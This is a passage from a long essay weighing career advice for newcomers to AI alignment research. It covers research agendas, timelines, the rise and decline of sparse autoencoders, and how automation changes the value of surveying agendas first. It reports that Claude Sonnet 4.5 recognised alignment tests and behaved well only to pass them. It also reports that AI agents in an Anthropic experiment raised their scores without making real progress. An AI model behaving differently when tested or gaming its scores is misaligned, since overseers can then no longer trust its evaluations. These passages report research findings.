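On this view, several agendas are worth pursuing, but none would reach the goal just by adding more people. TsviBT thinks that research which makes AI's risks obvious to outsiders may well matter more at the moment than alignment research proper, because it could help slow AI development. A newcomer who shares that aim could join an experimental team such as Perez's and still do work TsviBT values.

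The analogy is vivid partly because people have since built rockets, so we can say that grinding leads to lenses and calculus to trajectories. An ancient Greek couldn't have sorted these activities by their usefulness, and nobody today has seen a solution to alignment. TsviBT is fairly candid about this uncertainty. When a commenter suggested that he debate a researcher in agent foundations, he said he didn't know whether they would disagree. He also described his belief that a better kind of approach exists as basically a guess about methodology.

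Others share his pessimism. In a discussion about funding newcomers, one participant, who didn't speak for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), guessed that MIRI thinks "roughly no existing research is hopeworthy" and doesn't expect this to change soon. The participant held the same view. Another participant compared the field to physics that had an Aristotle and needed an Einstein, with no Newton in between. This person guessed that perhaps five or ten of the 213 research problems on a published list could lead to meaningful progress on the core of alignment, though many more might help a little with short-term safety. If that's right, a newcomer who picks a problem from the list at random has at most about a one in twenty chance of choosing one of those five or ten.

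### What would show that the field has matured?

This dispute is partly about AI rather than the field. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues say that if AGI comes soon, they expect the first truly dangerous systems to look roughly like today's language models. They accept that anyone who expects something wildly different will be less excited about their work and basically all other empirical safety work. The field can build on the experiments of the past few years if they're right about the resemblance, but many of those experiments may turn out to be of little use if they're wrong. TsviBT's advice deliberately presumes nothing about how AGI will resemble current AI.

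People also judge a field's maturity by different tests. One commenter under TsviBT's post wanted a scientific theory that gives strong reasons to expect a technique to keep working in future models, and knew of nobody at Anthropic who could offer one. A commenter under the DeepMind post thought that a field has a paradigm once its methods can solve practical problems like the ones Nanda's team proposes to work on. Alignment clearly doesn't have the theory the first commenter wanted, but parts of interpretability have begun to meet the second commenter's standard.

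Both tests are reasonable, but they serve different purposes. People built useful steam engines before anyone had a good theory of heat, but some of the boilers exploded. A newcomer who thinks society can survive a few alignment failures can accept methods that work in practice. If she thinks society might not recover from the first serious failure, she needs a reason to trust a method before anyone relies on it, and no existing agenda provides one yet.

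### Ngo's ranking and the objections to it

Even researchers who think that some agendas deserve more people disagree about which ones. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo sorted the field as it stood in 2023:

| Ngo's judgement in 2023 | Kinds of work |
|---|---|
| Most promising | Scalable oversight; mechanistic interpretability; alignment theory (formal frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI) |
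| Valuable but less central | Evaluations; searching for inputs that make a misaligned system misbehave; threat modelling |
| Overrated by many newcomers | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns what a person wants while working with them; natural abstractions; work that relies on AIs caring only about the next step |

Ngo wasn't optimistic that any of the theoretical directions he listed would work out. He called them "promising" because he thought they dealt with such fundamental problems that even partial success could be a big deal. He gave the example of Darwin's finches, since few people could have guessed that variation in their beaks would help explain nearly all of biology.

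Ngo told newcomers that Wentworth's own agenda, natural abstractions, was overrated by putting it in the bottom row, and he linked to two critiques of it. A commenter who had read both replied that the critics found the agenda's core intuitions promising and saw its weaknesses elsewhere. Ngo tells people to judge a direction by its core intuitions, so the commenter argued that, by Ngo's own standard, natural abstractions might be a better choice than average for a newcomer. Another commenter thought that some study of abstraction would be essential to alignment, but wasn't sure that it had to be Wentworth's version.

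The reply has merit, since Perez would send more people to an agenda with sound intuitions and weak execution. But a newcomer may not be able to improve the execution, especially if it is weak because the mathematics is very hard.

Ngo's ranking had changed by December 2025. In the comments on Nanda and colleagues' post, he wrote that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were approximately the only two parts of AI safety that seemed "robustly good" to him. Scalable oversight, which he had listed first in 2023, was no longer among them. He felt confused about whether many other kinds of work, including evaluations and almost all governance, did good, did harm or roughly cancelled out. Ngo had therefore come to think better of agent foundations, the area in which people usually place Wentworth's work, though he may still have considered natural abstractions overrated.

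Ngo was also unhappy with the reasoning behind the DeepMind team's change of direction. He argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. He asked readers to imagine Newton trying to predict how mechanics would change the world before he had invented it, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements, and that several existing lines of work could prevent a catastrophe. Ngo answered that he didn't think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence, but that work without something principled behind it helps only if people get lucky, and can easily do harm.

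### Whom should a newcomer believe?

Shah and Ngo have both thought about alignment for years, and they disagree about whether most of the field's work is clearly worth doing. Ines can't settle that by counting senior researchers on each side, but she can find out which of their disagreements she is able to check. She could read the two critiques of natural abstractions in an evening and see whether they attack its core intuitions. She can't find out as quickly whether engineering work on alignment does more good than harm, because that depends on how hard alignment is.

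Perez says his advice is only for people who like his research. The caveat is sensible, but the people who most need the advice are the least able to judge the research. A newcomer who wants to use the advice properly first has to form at least a rough opinion of his agenda, which is part of the work that the advice to begin quickly was supposed to spare her.

Advice on how to do research seems to last longer than advice on which research to do. Ngo's ranking of agendas changed within three years, but his advice to find a good mentor doesn't depend much on the ranking. Nanda's advice to try to break a result before trusting it is useful on almost any experimental agenda.

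It also helps to check whether advisers who use the same name for a field mean the same work. Ngo recommended mechanistic interpretability in 2023 and still thought well of it in 2025. But he valued the ambition to understand networks scientifically, and Nanda's team had just moved away from the most ambitious version of that. A newcomer who assumed that both were endorsing the same work would have missed this disagreement.

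### Sparse autoencoders, from hope to doubt

The rise and partial fall of one interpretability method shows what can happen to somebody who joins a popular agenda early.

As a language model processes a word, each layer of the network produces a list of perhaps thousands of numbers. A single number often doesn't match a single concept, because the layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition, and in a 2023 post Ngo named work on solving it as one of three strands of interpretability research.

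A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to unpack the list. Leaving out a constant, it rewrites the layer's activity x as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction that researchers hope will match one concept, and each f is the amount of that concept present. There are many more directions than neurons, but the autoencoder is trained to use only a few at a time, so nearly every f is zero for any given word. Researchers can collect the texts that make one f large. If those texts are all about bridges, the matching d is probably a direction for bridges.

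Researchers scored an autoencoder by how far its sum was from x and how many directions it needed. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, made the method popular, and Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on it. Nanda and colleagues later explained that they had hoped it would turn any of a model's internal activity into something people could read, which would have made many other tasks far easier.

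The method still worked on the largest models, and the team found designs with better scores. But looking back, they felt they had learned little in the first six months about whether their hope was justified, because nobody knew what the score meant. A perfect score would have been wonderful but was very unlikely, and nobody could say how small an error was small enough or what a slightly smaller error would let people do.

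They learned much more from trying the autoencoders on actual tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from readable concepts would hold up better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The autoencoders did similarly poorly when researchers used them to try to make models forget things. They did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. For instance, the autoencoders revealed that models have internal markers for whether they know anything about a particular person or thing.

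When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern linked to being tested from the model's internal activity, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The pattern that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although Nanda's team would certainly have predicted in 2024 that they would make this kind of task easier.

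In his September 2025 guide, Nanda wrote that the field was at the tail end of a fad for incremental work on sparse autoencoders, and he included some of his own papers in the criticism. He meant small improvements to the design and projects that tried the method on some task just to see what happened, not the method as a whole. The same guide lists knowing how to use a sparse autoencoder, though not how to train one, among the essential skills for a newcomer's first month.

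He had also changed his mind about the larger goal of reverse-engineering a whole model into something people could understand. He used to be very excited about it, but now thought it "basically doomed". Models seemed to him to have some understandable high-level structure and then a very long tail of odd rules that nobody would ever finish listing. Three months later, he and his colleagues said more cautiously that they couldn't rule out the goal working with more time and money, and described it as one bet among several.

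Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey attributes it mainly to the needs of present-day safety work. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read a model's written reasoning may catch less. Anthropic also needs to explain why its models misbehaved in particular incidents, which often depends on what a model was "thinking". The team is continuing some basic research on how models think and generalize.

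Researchers kept working on the method after both changes. A June piece in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), written through the company's fellowship program, calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and develops a new variety. Some newer tools use a closely related idea. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. The text replaces the short list of directions. Besides scoring how well the second model rebuilt the activity, they gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents did better than agents without it.

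### What an early apprentice would have lost and kept

A researcher who joined a team in January 2024 to design better sparse autoencoders and stayed for 18 months would have finished a couple of months before Nanda called such work a fad.

He would have lost most of the value of his results, because a design with a slightly smaller error doesn't matter much once few people are waiting for better designs. He would also have missed the chance to spend those months on something less crowded. Nanda and colleagues think it is much easier to have a large impact on the interpretability of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than on sparse autoencoders, because so few people have explored the former. He would also be applying for jobs with papers much like everyone else's.

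Tomas would still have kept a good deal. Nanda and colleagues list skills that carry over from interpretability to other safety work, such as manipulating a model's internals and testing several explanations of a strange behaviour when nobody knows the right answer. He would have practised both. He could use sparse autoencoders for exploration, and would find natural language autoencoders easy to understand. He'd probably also have a mentor willing to recommend him to employers.

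That list of skills deserves some caution because it comes from people who made the move successfully and were inviting others to follow them. Someone who had spent 18 months only tuning autoencoders would have fewer of those skills, and someone who moved into theory would have less use for them. Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to the people who started on sparse autoencoders in 2024.

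Advisers who tell newcomers to start quickly can point out that reading didn't settle any of this. Experienced researchers at two of the best-equipped teams believed in sparse autoencoders, and it took experiments to change minds at Google DeepMind. If Tomas had spent a month comparing agendas first, he would probably have chosen sparse autoencoders anyway, because he would have found Ngo recommending interpretability, including work on superposition, and both teams enthusiastic.

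Advisers who want newcomers to form their own view can answer that the useful experiments came late because too few people had asked what purpose a better score served. One commenter under the DeepMind post, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, called the disappointment entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of worshipping geniuses, though many readers disagreed. The complaint would be more convincing if the commenter had predicted which tests the method would fail, since someone who doubted every agenda in 2021 would also have been right about this one. Another commenter had stopped working on mechanistic interpretability almost a year before the announcement, with a general sense that the ambitious version wasn't working out, but had struggled to make the case concrete.

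Tomas could have asked on his first day, "If our error fell by half, what could anyone do that they can't do now?" He wouldn't have needed research taste to ask this, and back-chaining and Wentworth's Hamming questions both lead to questions like it. But in January 2024 his mentor could reasonably have answered that people might be able to read any part of a model. The question would have helped most if they had also agreed on a test and a date. For example, they could have agreed to stop in March unless the readable classifier beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. Nanda's team now tries to get a clear sign within two weeks of whether a direction is working.

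The case is better evidence for Wentworth's view of the field than for TsviBT's. Two leading teams turned away from their main goal within about a year of each other, so newcomers shouldn't assume that anyone has settled what the field is trying to do. But the same teams came away with methods that expose problems in real models. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody is making progress, unless one already believes that future AI will be so different that none of these methods will apply to it.

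Researchers may also change their minds again. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes the evidence behind Goodfire's claim that neurons are readable. In one experiment, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the big companies knows whether this holds for their private designs. If it does, full reverse engineering may be less hopeless than Nanda came to think, and an apprentice who abandoned it in 2025 on his advice would have left too early.

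## How much time each adviser assumes is left

A newcomer with ten years to work can join the wrong agenda, notice after three, and still have seven for a better one. With two years, she may get only one choice, which seems like a reason to choose carefully, but doing so also uses up a larger share of her time. Short timelines make both choosing badly and choosing slowly more harmful, so they aren't enough on their own to justify starting now.

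Few of the advisers give a number for the time left. Everything in the last column of this table is inferred from their advice.

| Adviser | What the adviser states | What the advice seems to assume (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Pauliina (2025) | Short timelines are the first of four conditions for following the advice | A few years at most |
| Ngo (2023) | Timelines are short enough to affect the choice of PhD supervisor | At least about the length of a PhD |
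| Wentworth (2021) | A median of maybe 10 to 15 years | Several years for theory before anyone has to apply it |
| TsviBT (2025) | No date for AGI, but solving alignment may take decades | AGI is far off, or people will delay it |
| Nanda (2025) | Argues from feedback loops, not from a date | Long enough to learn a skill and use it |
| Perez (2024) | Argues that some promising agendas are short of people | Nothing definite |

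### Reading the advice for its timelines

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* refers to short timelines but doesn't specify how short. Its author, Pauliina, wants people to try for an international agreement in 2026–2027, which suggests that Pauliina expects a few years at most. One commenter liked the advice but didn't think it was specific to short timelines, saying that in every field they knew, people who did whatever they saw needed doing got further than people who waited for a vacancy.

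That seems right about starting, but timelines matter more when deciding whether to live without a salary. A second commenter pointed out that most people can find four to eight hours a week alongside a job, so they can decide separately whether to start and whether to quit. Ines, the physics graduate, loses little by starting in her evenings, whether AGI is two years away or twenty. If she quits a job to do it, she is betting that the next year or two are unusually important. A third commenter warned that AI may have changed the job market in odd ways by the time someone's savings run out.

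Discussing mentors in *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo writes that "PhDs are long enough, and timelines short enough" that students should make sure their supervisor wants to supervise alignment-relevant work. He doesn't tell them to avoid PhDs. Someone who expected AGI within two years probably would have, so in 2023 Ngo was presumably allowing for at least five years or so (inferred). He is also mildly impatient about government careers, and suggests taking the standard advice and then figuring out how to go faster, for example with a short master's degree.

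Wentworth says how much time he expects is left and how much that matters. In *The Plan*, written in 2021, he gave a gut estimate of a median of maybe 10 to 15 years, or roughly 2031 to 2036. He wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* the same year, so he was probably assuming a similar figure when he told people to set their own direction.

But he also thought timelines weren't very relevant. He wouldn't change strategy much unless they fell to around 18 to 24 months, the time he would allow for building something out of whatever theory existed by then. He expected the building to take less than a year and added the rest as a margin for delays. Until timelines were that short, he thought even partial progress on the basic confusions about agency was worth far more than anything else he could do. If he had learned in 2021 that AGI was two years away, he would have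 spent a few more months on his algorithms for finding abstractions, then mostly applied them to interpretability.

By this rule, a newcomer with five years left should do the same thing as one with twenty. The rule only works if the unfinished theory is useful when time runs out. Wentworth expected that in about five years the field would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and tools. Those five years end around now. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he wrote that the plan hadn't changed much, and it still starts with sorting out the confusions. So anyone who adopts his rule today should ask what theory they could apply if the last 18 months began tomorrow.

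TsviBT gives no date for AGI in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He imagines some theorists saying that their approach "could work in a small number of decades", and he guesses that an approach nobody has found yet could solve alignment within 50 years. Both are guesses about how long the work will take, not how long people have to do it. He also says that ordinary science is too slow to solve alignment, which only makes sense if he has some deadline in mind (inferred).

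TsviBT wants to deal with the shortage of time by stopping research on AI capabilities, which he thinks is more important than working on alignment, and by making humans more intelligent, which he considers a better investment. If capabilities research continues and AGI arrives in five years, a newcomer who took his research advice probably won't have finished anything in time. His advice is consistent, but it depends on political success that the newcomer's research wouldn't bring about.

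Nanda's case for speed in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* would be just as strong if AGI were fifty years away, because people would still learn fastest where feedback is quick. His doubts about PhDs don't depend on AGI either, since he objects that a PhD takes four to six years that someone could spend gaining direct experience in industry. He tells PhD students to look seriously at their other options at least every six months and to be willing to leave. That habit would suit anyone unsure about timelines, whatever agenda they have joined.

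### Forecasts from November 2026

In 2021, Wentworth's 18 to 24 months was a remote contingency. Some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research within that time:

- Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes a change of mind. Earlier in the year Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Patel now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.
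- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down much. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather use AI researchers alone than the best human team in the world without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.
- Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, again if nobody slows down. Their conversation appears in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).
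- Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) records a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project. They considered an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that it produces systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance of this before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

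Much of the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo is about whether better AIs can keep speeding up AI progress without more computers, by using the same computing power more efficiently to build still better AIs. Kokotajlo expects this to speed up progress a lot, while Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence that it will continue for long.

Patel was persuaded partly by AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and partly by evidence from inside the companies. METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three months embedded at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its own use of AI.

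The same METR report was the main reason Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A newcomer who had planned around that date would have seen her remaining time shrink by about a year between August and November. Another report could reverse that change, so she needs a plan that is tolerable for several of these dates.

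The forecasters are also predicting different events. Ines's useful work might end when AI does research better than she can, or later, if people still need to direct it. It might end earlier if companies have already decided how to build the systems that matter. From December 2026, the end of 2027 is about a year away, the end of 2029 about three, and 2040 more than thirteen.

### What a survey costs

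A rough calculation, which none of the advisers makes, shows how much those dates matter. Suppose Ines has T months of useful work left and would produce one unit of value a month on the agenda she'd pick today. If she starts at once, she produces T units. If she first compares agendas for s months, she has T − s months left, and her better choice raises the value of each by a fraction g. The survey pays if

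(1 + g)(T − s) > T, which is the same as g > s/(T − s).

The table gives the smallest improvement that would make a survey worth the time. The 80,000 Hours adviser recommends the two dozen hours of reading, which are counted against Nanda's 200-hour month.

| Length of survey | 12 months left | 36 months left | 120 months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 33% | 9% | 2.6% |
| Two weeks | 4.3% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
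| Two dozen hours | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

With a year left, a three-month survey has to make every later month a third more valuable to be worthwhile, which is a large improvement to expect. With ten years left, almost any improvement would justify it. But the surveys people recommend are mostly in the lower two rows, where the improvement needed is small even on the shortest timeline. Short timelines are therefore a poor argument against spending two weeks on reading, though they are a good one against spending a quarter of the remaining time on it.

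Ines doesn't know T. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be 12 months or 120. Her expected working time is 66 months if she starts at once and 63 if she takes the three-month survey, so the survey has to improve her later work by 4.8% to make up for the lost time. That is much closer to the ten-year figure than to the one-year figure, because most of her expected working months come from the long scenario. If she thinks each month counts ten times as much when AGI is near, because so little would be ready, the required improvement rises to about 16%.

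The formula also treats the survey as the only way to learn, but people learn about agendas by working on projects too. Suppose she has 36 months, and a three-month survey would lead her to an agenda 20% better than her first pick. Surveying first gives her 33 × 1.2 = 39.6 units. If she starts at once and her projects lead her to the same agenda after a year, she gets 12 + 24 × 1.2 = 40.8. Surveying first is better only if she would otherwise have taken more than 18 months to find that agenda.

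Changing agendas also takes time. If she loses two months to learning new tools and finding new collaborators, the 18 months shrink to six. Switching between two experimental agendas could take a few weeks, while switching between experiments and theory could take a year or more. So a newcomer has more reason to compare her options before she starts if she is choosing between experiments and theory than if she is choosing between two kinds of probe.

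The value of the agendas matters more than any of this. Ngo calls research "very heavy-tailed", meaning that a few projects and directions account for most of the value. Suppose five agendas look equally good from outside, but four produce one unit of value a month and the fifth produces ten. A researcher who picks blindly can expect 2.8 units a month. If she has only 12 months left, a three-month survey is worthwhile if it raises her chance of picking the best agenda from 20% to a little over 30%. With 120 months left, it only has to raise the chance to about 21%.

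Ngo says a very successful model of a big question, such as timelines, might triple his confidence in a claim, from 25% to 75%, while one plan for governing AI could be ten or a hundred times as effective as another. If research agendas differ as much, Ines should spend less effort refining her timelines and more asking which agendas could work at all.

She also has to be able to tell which agenda is best. If her chance of picking it is still 20% after three months of reading, she has lost three months. Nanda doubts that beginners have the taste for this. The calculation doesn't test whether he's right, but it does show how small an improvement in their odds would make the reading worthwhile.

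### When a short deadline favours comparing first

Research often produces nothing of value until someone finishes it. Suppose Ines, a researcher, can complete only one of two agendas. One yields one unit of value after nine months of work and the other yields ten units after 48 months, but she doesn't know which is which. She can pick one at random today or spend three months finding out how long each takes.

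| Months left | Pick at random today | Three-month survey first |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 60 | 5.5 | 10 |

With 24 months left, she has a 50% chance of joining the long agenda, which she couldn't finish in time. Choosing blindly is therefore worth half a unit on average. If she takes the survey, she finds the short agenda, completes it by month 12 and gets a full unit. The short deadline makes comparing more valuable here because it leaves too little time to finish the long agenda.

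When T is 11 months, the survey leaves too little time even for the short agenda, so she should start right away. At 50 months, the survey uses up exactly the time the long agenda needed, and at 60 months it becomes well worth doing again. No single value of T separates the people who should start at once from those who should compare agendas first.

In the 24-month case, Ines also needed to know only that the better-paid agenda takes four years. She could have learned this by asking someone on each agenda, "If this goes well, when could anyone first use it?" Researchers are often too optimistic about such dates, but their answers would probably still distinguish a nine-month agenda from a four-year one. Asking takes an afternoon, and it may be the most useful part of a survey for a newcomer with short timelines.

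Wentworth would object that the example assigns no value to 21 months of work on a 48-month agenda. He thinks partial understanding is worth having and that someone can build on it at the end. If a half-finished theory is worth even a fifth as much as a finished one, the long agenda also beats the short one at 24 months. Researchers who disagree about whether to begin long theoretical projects now could therefore have the same timelines but value a half-finished theory differently.

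### Does the demand for iterators depend on timelines?

A commenter on MATS's 2024 study expected extra iterators to achieve less once an agenda had a hundred people working on it. The commenter thought training more of them might still be worthwhile if AGI was close and the field needed usable research quickly.

yams thought the field would need more iterators even if timelines were long, because it had a large backlog of experiments and was growing slowly compared with what it needed. yams would have raised the commenter's hundred "by a few" orders of magnitude, which means tens of thousands of people at least. In support, yams cited a remark that ex-physicists attribute to Paul Dirac, that just after relativity second-rate physicists could do first-rate work.

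The two were partly talking about different things, since the commenter was imagining one agenda that fills up, while yams had in mind a whole field with many agendas and too few managers. yams agreed that adding more of the same talent has diminishing returns, and thought five iterators, an amplifier and a connector would achieve more on interpretability than thirty iterators.

The Dirac comparison assumes that alignment already has a theory comparable to relativity. Physicists in the 1920s could use their new theory to decide which calculations were worth doing, and TsviBT denies that alignment has anything like that. Researchers can also come up with many experiments on a mistaken agenda as easily as on a good one, so a backlog of experiments doesn't show that the agenda is good.

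Both sides assumed that people would run the experiments. That was reasonable in 2024, but if AI agents can work through the backlog, demand for human iterators could fall whether AGI comes in two years or fifteen.

### What automation does to the remaining time

AI won't necessarily take over all alignment research at once. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates three kinds:

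- Empirical research means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for.
- Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it.
- Direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data.

Cotton-Barratt expects AI to automate empirical research first, because it needs nearly the same abilities as the AI capabilities research that companies are already automating. Conceptual research is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable signal of progress to train on. Cotton-Barratt groups designing benchmarks and metrics with conceptual research, although today empirical researchers usually do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part.

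Researchers at Anthropic ran into this difficulty when they had AI agents work in parallel on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents sent their predictions to a separate system, which returned a score. The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' workspace, but some agents still found ways to raise the score without making real progress. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Someone still had to notice the cheating and decide what a better score would measure.

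Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a much larger experiment with a similar result, in which 35 laboratories let 936 AI agents run their own research for twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents were good at checking claims. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But they produced few new ideas, and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that they still needed human guidance. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks whose success is easy to verify, where agents are making progress, from open-ended research.

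If Cotton-Barratt is right about the order, T is different for each kind of work. Suppose AI takes over running experiments after 12 months and choosing them after 36. If Ines spends three months comparing agendas, she loses a quarter of the time she has left to run experiments, but she gets three months of practice at choosing them, which people will still need to do for another two years. The formula leaves out the value of that practice.

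Better tools also make later months more productive than earlier ones. If Ines's output doubles after six months because her AI assistants improve, she does the equivalent of 18 months' work at her current rate in a year, and only three of those in the first three months. The three-month survey then needs to improve her later work by 20%, not 33%, to make up for the time it takes. Earlier months could be worth more for work that others need soon, such as a safety test that a company could use on its next model.

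Skipping experiments would still be risky. Cotton-Barratt argues that people should do more of the work that complements automated experiments, especially specifying what to measure. Someone who has never seen a metric fail will probably be bad at that. Nanda expects deep engineering skill, such as designing complicated software and working in a large codebase, to be much harder to automate than shallow coding. A newcomer could reasonably spend less time learning to write experiment code by hand, while still taking the time to find out why a good-looking result was wrong.

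Patel gives a reason to doubt that conceptual work will be done by humans for long. The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that there is very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Patel argues that progress in machine learning has needed persistence and ideas from neighbouring fields far more than new theory, so AI doesn't have to ask deep questions to transform the field.

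Whether that carries over to alignment depends on how mature the field is. If alignment mostly needs people to try many sensible ideas against good tests, AI could soon do much of the work. TsviBT believes the field hasn't stated its problems well, in which case no good tests exist. Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and hopes AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. Under that plan, people may help most beforehand by working out how to recognise a solution (inferred). Cotton-Barratt thinks that if people could automate conceptual research well, they would be nearly done.

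Automation also affects which projects are worth picking. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that when Averroes Labs let 120 AI agents each choose an AI safety project, their choices were as crowded as if the agents had been spread evenly over about 60 projects. When the same agents listed options, weighted them by promise and let a random number generator choose, the equivalent number of projects rose to about 890. There are 7,140 possible pairs among 120 agents, so about 119 pairs would share a project when the agents chose directly, and about eight when they used the random number generator.

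Listing the options and then picking the favourite didn't clearly help, because copies of a model tend to have the same favourite. Fantl couldn't measure how much is lost when the random draw sends an agent to a less promising project.

According to Fantl, people spread out far more than agents do, so Ines has less need of a random draw. But she has a new reason to be careful about how she uses AI in her survey. If she asks a model for the most promising project in AI safety, many other newcomers and agents are probably getting much the same answer. Even if the project is good, an agent may already be working on it by the time she is ready to start. She would do better to ask for twenty candidates and the strongest objection to each, then look for one where her knowledge of physics makes the objection seem weaker than the model's answer suggests.
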